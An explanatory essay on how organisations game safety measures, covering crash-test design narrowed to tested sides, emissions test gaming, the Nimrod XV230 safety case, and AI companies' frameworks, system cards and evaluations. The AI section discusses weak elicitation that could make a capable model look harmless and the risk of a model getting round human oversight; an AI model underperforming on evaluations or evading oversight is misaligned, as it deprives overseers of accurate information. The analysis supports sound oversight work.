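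The companies that improved only what was tested resemble the Chinese officials who cleaned up only the water that their monitors sampled. The people these companies neglected may have been no less safe than before.

### What the comparison can prove

The evidence that the rule reduced deaths is fairly strong. If the redesigned cars had just been safer in general, people in them should also have survived more frontal and rear-end crashes, but Wu found no significant change in either. This does not rule out the effect of other changes aimed at side crashes. For example, a separate side test with a smaller dummy began in 2003 and may have helped smaller people in the newest cars in the study.

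The evidence about companies is weaker, because nobody assigned commitment or ability to them at random. A company that recalls cars promptly and employs measurement specialists may also have more money or more cautious customers. The thesis covers only 46 brands, so dividing them by two characteristics leaves few in each group. The similar pattern in the two versions does strengthen the evidence, because they used different measures (annual reports, news coverage and defect investigations in one, recalls and citations in the other).

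The finding of "no significant improvement" is also consistent with a substantial benefit, as well as with none. Among companies that scored low on both measures used in the thesis, the chance of dying for people unlike the dummy fell by an estimated 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.9. The average chance of dying in these crashes was 3.6%, so a fall of 1.9 points would be substantial.

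### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, runs its own crash tests. In 2012 it introduced the *small overlap* test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, on the driver's side. A crash like this, for example into a tree or utility pole, largely misses the energy-absorbing structures in the middle of the car.

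Only about 10% of the first cars tested earned a "good" rating. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models earned a good rating. IIHS then crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one of them did well enough for a good rating on the passenger side. In the table, *intrusion* is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the passenger compartment.

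| Model | Result on passenger's side | Intrusion compared with driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more, perhaps by chance |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually the same |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more, perhaps by chance |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more |
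| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door opened in the crash, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off. When engineers removed the bumper covers, only these two models looked different on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which an inspector could not have seen. The Encore lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags.

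About four of the seven models had clearly stronger protection on the driver's side, which was the side tested. This was not necessarily cynical, since every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. IIHS had itself encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. But passenger protection mattered too, because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

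A comparison with an older test suggests that incentives explain much of the gap. IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in its *moderate overlap* test, which involves 40% of the car's width, and both did well enough for a good rating. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car, so a manufacturer selling the same model worldwide had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test at the time.

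IIHS began to rate the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top safety award for 2018. In the first group of 13 midsize cars, IIHS (2017) rated ten good, one acceptable and two marginal, and none had a poor or marginal structure. These cars were a different class of vehicle from the small SUVs, so the two groups do not give a clean before-and-after comparison. Midsize SUVs tested the following year did worse. *Crash tests reveal range of problems for midsize SUVs* (FenderBender, 2018) reports that six of eight were good or acceptable, but that the faults in the group included a structural collapse and an airbag that did not inflate. By March 2023 almost every model was rated good on both sides.

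The driver-side test seems to have saved lives. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars with a good rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one, after adjustment for the car's weight and type and for differences between drivers. The figure covers all frontal crashes because federal records do not identify the small overlap ones. An earlier IIHS study found that about a quarter of serious frontal crashes were of this type. If they also accounted for a quarter of the deaths, and the whole benefit came from them, the risk of dying in a small overlap crash must have fallen by nearly half.

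### When only the test result improves

A manufacturer may be able to pass an emissions test without making a cleaner car, whereas passing a crash test requires a stronger one. In 2007 the European Union announced that new cars would have to average 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, measured in a laboratory procedure that left manufacturers a lot of leeway. Cars used about 10% more fuel on the road than in the test in 2004, and the gap later grew to about 40%, according to figures from the economist Mathias Reynaert in Lubes'n'Greases. If a car's official figure was 100 and its real one 110, widening the gap to 40% could cut the official figure to 79, a 21% improvement, with no change in real emissions. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) attribute the growing gap to gaming. Gaming harmed the people the policy was meant to protect from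 emissions, but Reynaert and Sallee calculate that car buyers gained on balance, even when the ratings fooled them, because gaming cost manufacturers less than real improvements and part of the saving reached buyers through lower prices.

### One test, several tests or a surprise

A regulator could respond to cars designed narrowly for one test by adding tests, or by keeping manufacturers uncertain about which test they will face. To see how the choice affects manufacturers, suppose that strengthening one side of a car costs $30 and that a good rating adds $100 in profit per car.

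- If the regulator tests only the driver's side, the manufacturer strengthens that side and keeps $70. Strengthening the other side as well would cost another $30 and earn nothing.
- If a good rating requires passing on both sides, the manufacturer strengthens both and keeps $40.
- If the regulator picks one side at random after the design is final, strengthening one side gives an even chance of $100, so the manufacturer expects $50 less the $30 cost, or $20. Strengthening both brings in a certain $40, so the manufacturer strengthens both.

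The random test achieves as much as the two tests while wrecking half as many cars. Suppose instead that the rating is worth only $50. The manufacturer would still strengthen the driver's side for a single announced test, for a net gain of $20. With two tests or a random one it would do nothing, since strengthening both sides costs $60 and strengthening one gives at best an even chance of $50. A broader test therefore needs a bigger reward, or the manufacturer may not make even the improvement that a narrower test would have produced. Partial credit, such as an "acceptable" rating, reduces this risk.

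Random tests also make it harder for buyers to compare cars by their ratings, because two cars with the same grade might have passed different tests. A manufacturer that strengthened only one side of a car, and was lucky enough to have that side tested, would look as good as one that had strengthened both.

IIHS has combined fixed and unexpected tests. It announces the tests that count towards ratings, but its 2016 passenger-side crashes were research on models already on sale and did not affect any ratings. After those crashes revealed the weakness, IIHS made them a regular test. It also buys the cars for its regular tests from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one. Adding a test this way is slow, however. Five years passed between the first driver-side ratings and the first passenger-side ones, and cars sold in the meantime with weaker passenger-side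 protection remained on the road after the new ratings began.

Changing a test also helps once nearly every car passes it. IIHS started its own side test in 2003, partly because the barrier in the government's test was too low to strike a dummy's head, as the front of an SUV might. The IIHS test used dummies the size of a small woman. About one model in five was rated good at first, but almost all eventually were, and drivers of models rated good were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of those rated poor. In 2021 IIHS introduced a heavier and faster barrier that carries 82% more energy. The old test no longer distinguished between 18 midsize SUVs, all of which it rated good, but the new one rated two of them acceptable and six marginal, according to IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test*.

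A tester can also get more information from the same crash. IIHS's *About our tests* explains that technicians put greasepaint on the dummy's head to see what it touches. A near miss does not register on the dummy's sensors, but someone slightly taller might have been killed. Engineers also measure how far the structure has caved in, which matters to people of any size. NHTSA uses only the dummies' sensors in its side tests.

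Wu recommends using several measures and helping companies develop their own ability to test. Help with testing matters for companies that want to protect everyone but cannot tell whether they are succeeding, though it would do little for a company that can tell and does not care.

NHTSA has recently extended its ratings to cover pedestrian protection. In its first results, published in September 2026, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

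### The new female dummy

On 20 November 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the design of the THOR-05F, a new female dummy for frontal crash tests. Older female dummies were largely scaled-down male dummies. The new one has a female pelvis, neck and collarbone, and more than 150 sensors, including some that measure injury to the abdomen.

Supporters point out that women are 73% more likely than men to be injured in a head-on crash and 17% more likely to die in a crash. *Car-crash injury risks are higher for women* (McMurray and McAvoy, 2025) cites the same figures. It also reports that some American carmakers think the new dummy may exaggerate the risk of injury, and that IIHS is content with its existing female dummies.

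The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash has shrunk without the new dummy. NHTSA found that women's extra risk was 18% overall, but 6.3% in vehicles from 2010 to 2020 and 2.9% in those from 2015 to 2020. Stronger structures and tests with small dummies may both have contributed. These figures cover only deaths, so they do not show whether the gap in injuries has also shrunk. The new dummy's extra sensors may be most useful for injuries that people survive.

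Although the design had been announced, no regulatory test required the dummy in July 2026, and rating programmes were not expected to adopt it before 2027 or 2028, according to EcoloAuto's *Techno décryptée — THOR-05F*. The department will consider it for ratings and compliance tests only after publishing a final rule. NHTSA and the manufacturer, Humanetics, started building prototypes in 2015, and NHTSA later had to improve the chest and repeat its checks, according to *NHTSA’s THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026). NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) quotes an earlier complaint from Congress that the agency had been working on such dummies for almost 15 years.

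The new dummy also represents only one size of woman, 151 cm tall and 49 kg, and about 95% of women are larger. The Swedish researcher Astrid Linder, whose team built a dummy based on the average woman, objects that it does not represent the female population. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests with two car seats*, found that average-sized male and female dummies moved noticeably differently in the same seat, and concluded that testing with one sex gives too little information about the other. Those were rear impacts at 16 km/h, so the differences in a severe frontal crash could be larger or smaller. Still, a carmaker that protected the average man and a very small woman could not safely assume that it had protected the women in between.

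## The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft

British regulators ask whoever is responsible for an aircraft, a nuclear reactor or an oil platform to argue in writing that it is safe enough, because engineers cannot stage every accident that might happen to it. This document is called a *safety case*. The Ministry of Defence defined it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had investigated the loss of a Nimrod, quotes this definition in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

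A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. One claim might be that leaking fuel will not catch fire in a particular part of an aircraft. The evidence might be the measured temperature of the pipes nearby. The argument would have to explain, for example, why measurements from a new aircraft still hold after 30 years of wear.

### What an argument adds to a checklist

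The computer scientist Rushby points out in *Safety Cases for Certification* that safety standards usually list the evidence a manufacturer must produce but leave the claims and the argument unstated. This makes it hard to tell whether the evidence serves its purpose. For example, one standard measure in aviation records how thoroughly tests have exercised the decisions in a piece of software, and Rushby asks whether a good result is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the result exists without considering this question.

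A checklist covers only the hazards its writers thought of. The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, and the practice spread after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator produce one. *MASSC*, a manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, still gives the reasoning that operators understand their systems and so should have to identify and manage the risks instead of just following rules. Regulations required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that international standards for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste now recommend them too.

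### The loss of XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was flying over Helmand province in Afghanistan in support of NATO and Afghan troops. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They turned for Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013) says in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the fuselage that they could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

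Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, spent two years on the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names a fuel overflow during refuelling as the most likely source of the fire and a leaking coupling as the next most likely. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is fair as to where the fuel came from, since enemy forces cut short the examination of the site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt about what ignited the fuel.

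A duct in the Nimrod carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. According to a summary from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay beside one of the tanks. The danger built up in three stages as BAE's predecessors fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

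### How the safety case missed the fire hazard

The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence group that managed the fleet, was responsible for the safety case. BAE carried out the first two phases and the team carried out the third, between 2001 and 2005. BAE was therefore assessing designs that its own predecessors had produced, and it charged several hundred thousand pounds for the work. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

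The project team's superiors wanted savings, and the ministry's logistics organisation had a "Strategic Goal" of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer, quoted in the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, recalled that officers once had to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget". The team had a fairly junior person manage the safety case and did not make sure that BAE consulted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew that the safety case existed.

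Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare, as it was for BP's refineries. The relevant record was also much shorter than 30 years, since the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 15 years old and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. In 1998 an RAF review team had warned that far fewer people were trying to keep up the fleet's old level of activity. Notes of a meeting about the team's report dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

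BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, so the figures cannot be added. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was in both. For many open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had rushed the work and cut corners. Closing a hazard properly took engineering time, and BAE faced no consequences for leaving one open unless its customer checked.

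BAE presented its work at handover meetings in 2004 and gave the impression that the task was complete. The review concludes that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The customer's project team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave says elsewhere that the ministry's culture rewarded conformity more than awkward questions. Asking how many hazards remained open would have delayed a project that everyone at the meetings wanted to finish.

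The project team then had to classify the hazards that BAE had left unclassified, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that the hazard assessment contained a mistake and that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew later. A copy of the BBC's report is in the online forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

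Assessing hazard H73 did not require advanced analysis. Any argument that it was under control would have had to rely on at least one of the three claims below, and available information contradicted all three.

| Claim | Facts available before the crash |
|---|---|
| Fuel will not escape near the duct | Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s |
| The duct is not hot enough to ignite fuel | It reached about 400 degrees |
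| The crew could put out a fire | The bay was out of reach and had no fire suppression |

There was another warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod while the safety case was still in progress. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have led the ministry to deal with the fire risk and so prevented the loss of XV230. This is not certain, because somebody would still have had to pay for changes to an aircraft close to retirement. But a finding that the risk was intolerable would have been much harder to ignore than a hazard listed among many others in reports that nobody read.

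Both kinds of gaming seem to have occurred. The project team diverted effort from airworthiness to savings, which its superiors were counting. BAE's presentation was closer to misreporting, since it made an unfinished analysis look complete. Like the injury rate at BP, the completed document reassured people who might otherwise have acted.

### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. The safety cases were long and obscure, partly to justify consultants' invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, they tended to collect decades-old design documents and ignore the effects of age. Consultants might write an aircraft's safety case without ever examining the aircraft, and auditors checked that the process had been followed rather than whether the argument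 was sound.

He noted that Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. So the problem was not confined to the Ministry of Defence or to one contractor.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, which he has called "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. He wanted each aircraft type to have a single risk case, written by the armed services or their regulator instead of by industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He said risk cases should be "succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite".

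These changes would make it harder to hide an open hazard and would involve people who know where an aircraft leaks. They would not remove the pressure on the project team, because an air force that writes its own risk case still needs its aircraft to fly. The people writing the case can also be as complacent in a short document as in a long one.

The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority, which kept the name "safety case". Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors. However, SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by a working group of practitioners, concentrates on topics where the group still saw poor practice.

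### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers an explanation for why competent organisations would spend years on a document that did so little for safety. *Safety work* is whatever an organisation does for the stated purpose of managing safety, such as audits, training sessions and safety cases. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may or may not make operations safer. It also serves other purposes, which helps it survive even when it prevents no accidents.

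The Nimrod safety case satisfied a regulation, gave BAE a contract and let the project team report that the task was complete. Making the aircraft safer would have meant insulating the duct, fitting fire suppression or restricting refuelling, and completing the document did not ensure any of these.

*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found, from observing safety staff at work, that they concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social activities, and struggled to get physical changes made to the workplace. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice. This matches the experience of the RAF review team whose warnings went unheeded in 1998, though an ethnography cannot show how common the pattern is.

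When safety work of this kind piles up, it becomes *safety clutter*, meaning procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but may not make operations any safer. Clutter can even increase risk by creating negative beliefs and attitudes, according to the summary of Provan's 2020 talk, *Safety clutter and what to do about it*. It also takes time. A safety case can run to hundreds or even thousands of pages, as Provan remarks on The Safety of Work, his podcast with Rae. A second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

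Clutter is easier to define than to identify. Nobody can observe the accident that a procedure prevented, so managers risk blame for removing a procedure if something later goes wrong, but are rarely blamed for the time wasted by adding one. Some demonstration of safety is also necessary because regulators cannot examine every pipe themselves.

### Does arguing for safety bias the argument?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She thinks the task itself is the problem, because it invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, and may never search as hard for ways it could catch fire.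 *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's main ones. He too criticised safety cases written to prove an aircraft safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe.

The bias may also spread to the regulator. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators who read a well-made argument adopt its authors' way of thinking when they should be challenging it. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce an untainted safety case.

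Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, replied to Rae by asking why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not suffer badly from the same bias. In another message defending safety cases, from a related exchange titled *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, the writer notes that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors seem to approach it the same way. This is personal experience rather than a study, and it would also fit with assessors being biased under both systems. The writer also describes a bias that regulations can create. An international standard lets companies reuse software that is "proven in use", with requirements the writer considers weak, and the assumption about the Nimrod's 30 years of service was similar.

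Tim Kelly, who developed much of the theory of safety cases at the University of York, blames poor practice. One of his seven "traps", which Haddon-Cave lists with approval, is the "apologetic safety case", which makes excuses for a known problem to avoid redesigning the system. Another is a lack of people with the skills to challenge the argument. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also advised that a safety case should argue that risks are under control and say where more work is needed, instead of claiming that the system is safe. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the consultancy Adelard, had argued in 2000 that engineers should develop the safety case along with the system, while they can still change the design. That answers the complaint that safety cases only justify decisions already made, but the advice came too late for the Nimrod, which was designed in the 1960s.

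An adversarial reviewer could correct much of the authors' bias, but only by thinking independently. If the authors and the reviewer each overlook one serious hazard in five, and do so independently, together they miss only one in 25. A reviewer who shares the authors' assumptions will tend to overlook the same hazards, so together they may still miss one in five. QinetiQ was nominally the Nimrod project's independent adviser, but it had little to gain from delaying its customer's project, and it signed off the work without opening the reports.

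Leveson and Kelly both want somebody to look for ways the system could fail. They disagree about whether an organisation will do this reliably when it has to deliver a document arguing that the system is safe. The Nimrod case supports Leveson's view that the search can easily fail, but it cannot show that another method would have done better, because a project team that did not read a safety case might not have read a hazard analysis either.

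### Do safety cases improve safety?

Evidence could settle much of this dispute, but there is very little of it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases* and concluded that empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They described accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at York, the university most closely associated with the method, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits. The main earlier study, a 2017 report for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

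Habli and colleagues reject the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also take seriously the view that the effort would be better spent on detailed standards for each industry. They argue that safety cases are very likely to have some effect, because they at least take money from other safety activities.

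Accidents are too rare for researchers to measure directly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose that a fleet without safety cases has one catastrophic accident per 100 years of operation, and that safety cases would halve the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 fleet-years with safety cases and as many without. Companies are also unlikely to pay for two complete safety processes on the same system just to compare them.

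Habli and colleagues therefore suggest studying the steps by which a safety case is supposed to work. For aircraft software, researchers could compare a safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the records that an existing standard requires. They could use interviews and observation to see whether engineers gained a better understanding of how software failures lead to danger, then count safety incidents over five years of operation. A more rigorous argument may add little for a familiar system such as wheel brakes, but much more for an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway.

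No controlled comparison of this kind appears to have been completed by 2026, even though companies have begun to write safety cases for artificial intelligence. In the meantime, case studies inside companies are more practical than experiments. A researcher could record each problem that the people writing a safety case find, then check whether anyone changes the design in response.

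## Safety documents, tests and ratings at AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models, or *frontier* models, publish far more about safety than BAE did about the Nimrod. Governments, customers and journalists rely on this material because they cannot inspect the companies' computers or sit in on the meetings where managers decide to release a model. Outsiders can count at least six kinds of safety artefact:

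- *Safety frameworks*, in which a company sets out how it will look for severe risks, which test results call for stronger safeguards, and who decides.
- *System cards*, also called model cards or model reports, which come out with a new model and summarise its safety tests.
- *Evaluations*, which test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.
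- *Benchmark scores*, the results on standard sets of questions, which allow comparisons between models.
- *Signed pledges*, such as the commitments that companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.
- *Index grades*, which outside groups award to companies, largely on the basis of the other five.

Outsiders mostly cannot see the quality of the engineering behind these documents, tests and ratings. They do not know whether test systems are really cut off from the internet, how well a company protects its models from theft, or how closely it monitors the models its own staff use. They can read who is supposed to decide on a release, but they do not know who could actually stop one.

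Readers of a system card also cannot see how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call *elicitation*. A tester who asks each question once and gives the model no tools may record a low score for a model that would do much better with a search engine and ten attempts. A company that needs a low score before it can release a model could get one from a half-hearted test, and readers could not tell from the system card whether the model was harmless or poorly tested.

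### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares the Californian law with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The figures for fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

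| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with a yearly review and a published reason for any material change | The same |
| Report with each new model | Public, with summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement; a system card is enough | The same |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Confidential summary, normally every three months | The same |
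| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws require companies to describe how they handle topics such as security, outside assessment and the risk that a model gets round human oversight, but neither sets a minimum standard for most of these. Both also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which addresses misreporting but not effort diversion.

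Before passing its bill, the California Legislature amended it to remove assessments of companies' internal use of models from the public disclosures and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it regulates the quality of the engineering itself. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* shows that companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. But according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a company can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts prepared and the EU's AI Office published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a safety framework, which means that much of the evidence of compliance in Europe also consists of documents.

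### How good are the frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised in Seoul to write one. They gave each framework a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They then calculated a weighted average in each of four areas and gave the areas equal weight.

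| | Anthropic | Median company | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The right-hand column gives the scores of a hypothetical company that copied the best passage on each criterion from the existing frameworks. Its overall score of 54% suggests that most companies could improve their frameworks a lot by borrowing from each other, although a practice that suits one company may not suit another.

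Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on describing how they decide whether to release a model. They did much worse on giving anyone independent a say. Eight had no executive responsible for risk, and seven did not mention internal audit. OpenAI had a strong advisory group on paper, but the company's leaders could take decisions without it.

Stelling and colleagues stress that they assessed documents, not practice. A company can define a danger threshold clearly but set it far too high. It can also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share test results. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers research and system cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to wording. They gave firm commitments more credit than optional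 ones, and Google DeepMind's framework relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Google DeepMind could therefore raise its score by changing "may" to "will", even if its engineers did nothing differently. The new wording would still matter, because Californian law obliges a company to comply with its own framework. But that obligation also gives a company a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic, which already had a detailed voluntary policy, responded by publishing a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, but Stelling and colleagues also judged the older policy more comprehensive.

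### What test reports leave out

System cards have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in spring 2025. It compared their sections on chemical and biological weapons with STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know to judge such a test. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. No card fully described the elicitation or said what result would have shown the company's conclusion to be wrong.

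Individual tests scored lower than that combined total. The best-documented test in the Claude card met 11 of 23 criteria at least in part, and the best in the Gemini card met five of 19. STREAM was published after the cards, so the companies could not have written them to meet its criteria. But Reed and colleagues had picked cards that were detailed for their time, and other companies published less or nothing.

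The format of a test can change what its result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested no progress in a worrying ability. OpenAI had used a format in which each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran it in a harder format where the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio had not published its recommended format when the o3 system card came out, so this is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier format to hide anything. But a reader of the card could not have known how much the format mattered.

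Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Readers also learn little about the testers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 evaluation reports from companies and outside testers on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was evaluated, but 0.35 for explaining what access and resources the testers had, and 0.15 for explaining how companies had chosen and paid the testers.

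A system card can truthfully record that outsiders tested a model however little time they had, so the missing details matter more when testing is rushed. In July 2026 some outside testers said that companies were giving them days instead of weeks before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often share one connection to the model, with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

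### An index of company safety

The best-known attempt to grade companies on safety as a whole is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies, using evidence the institute had gathered on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts gave each company a grade in each area they covered and could weigh the indicators as they liked. A company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

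Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The indicators rest on four kinds of evidence. Some indicators could go in more than one row because a researcher could, for example, test a watermark as well as read about it.

| Kind of evidence | Indicators | Examples |
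|---|---|---|
| Documents and pledges | 15 | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, signing the EU code |
| Disclosures about practice | 15 | Evaluations carried out, outside testing, internal monitoring |
| Public record of conduct | 3 | Major incidents, military work, treatment of whistleblowers |
| Tested performance | 4 | Scores on four sets of safety benchmarks |

All four indicators of tested performance are in an area with nine indicators. If reviewers had weighted those nine equally, the four benchmarks would have determined about 7% of the overall grade (4/9 of one-sixth). Most of the rest depends on what companies write about themselves. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify these claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also cannot assess how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

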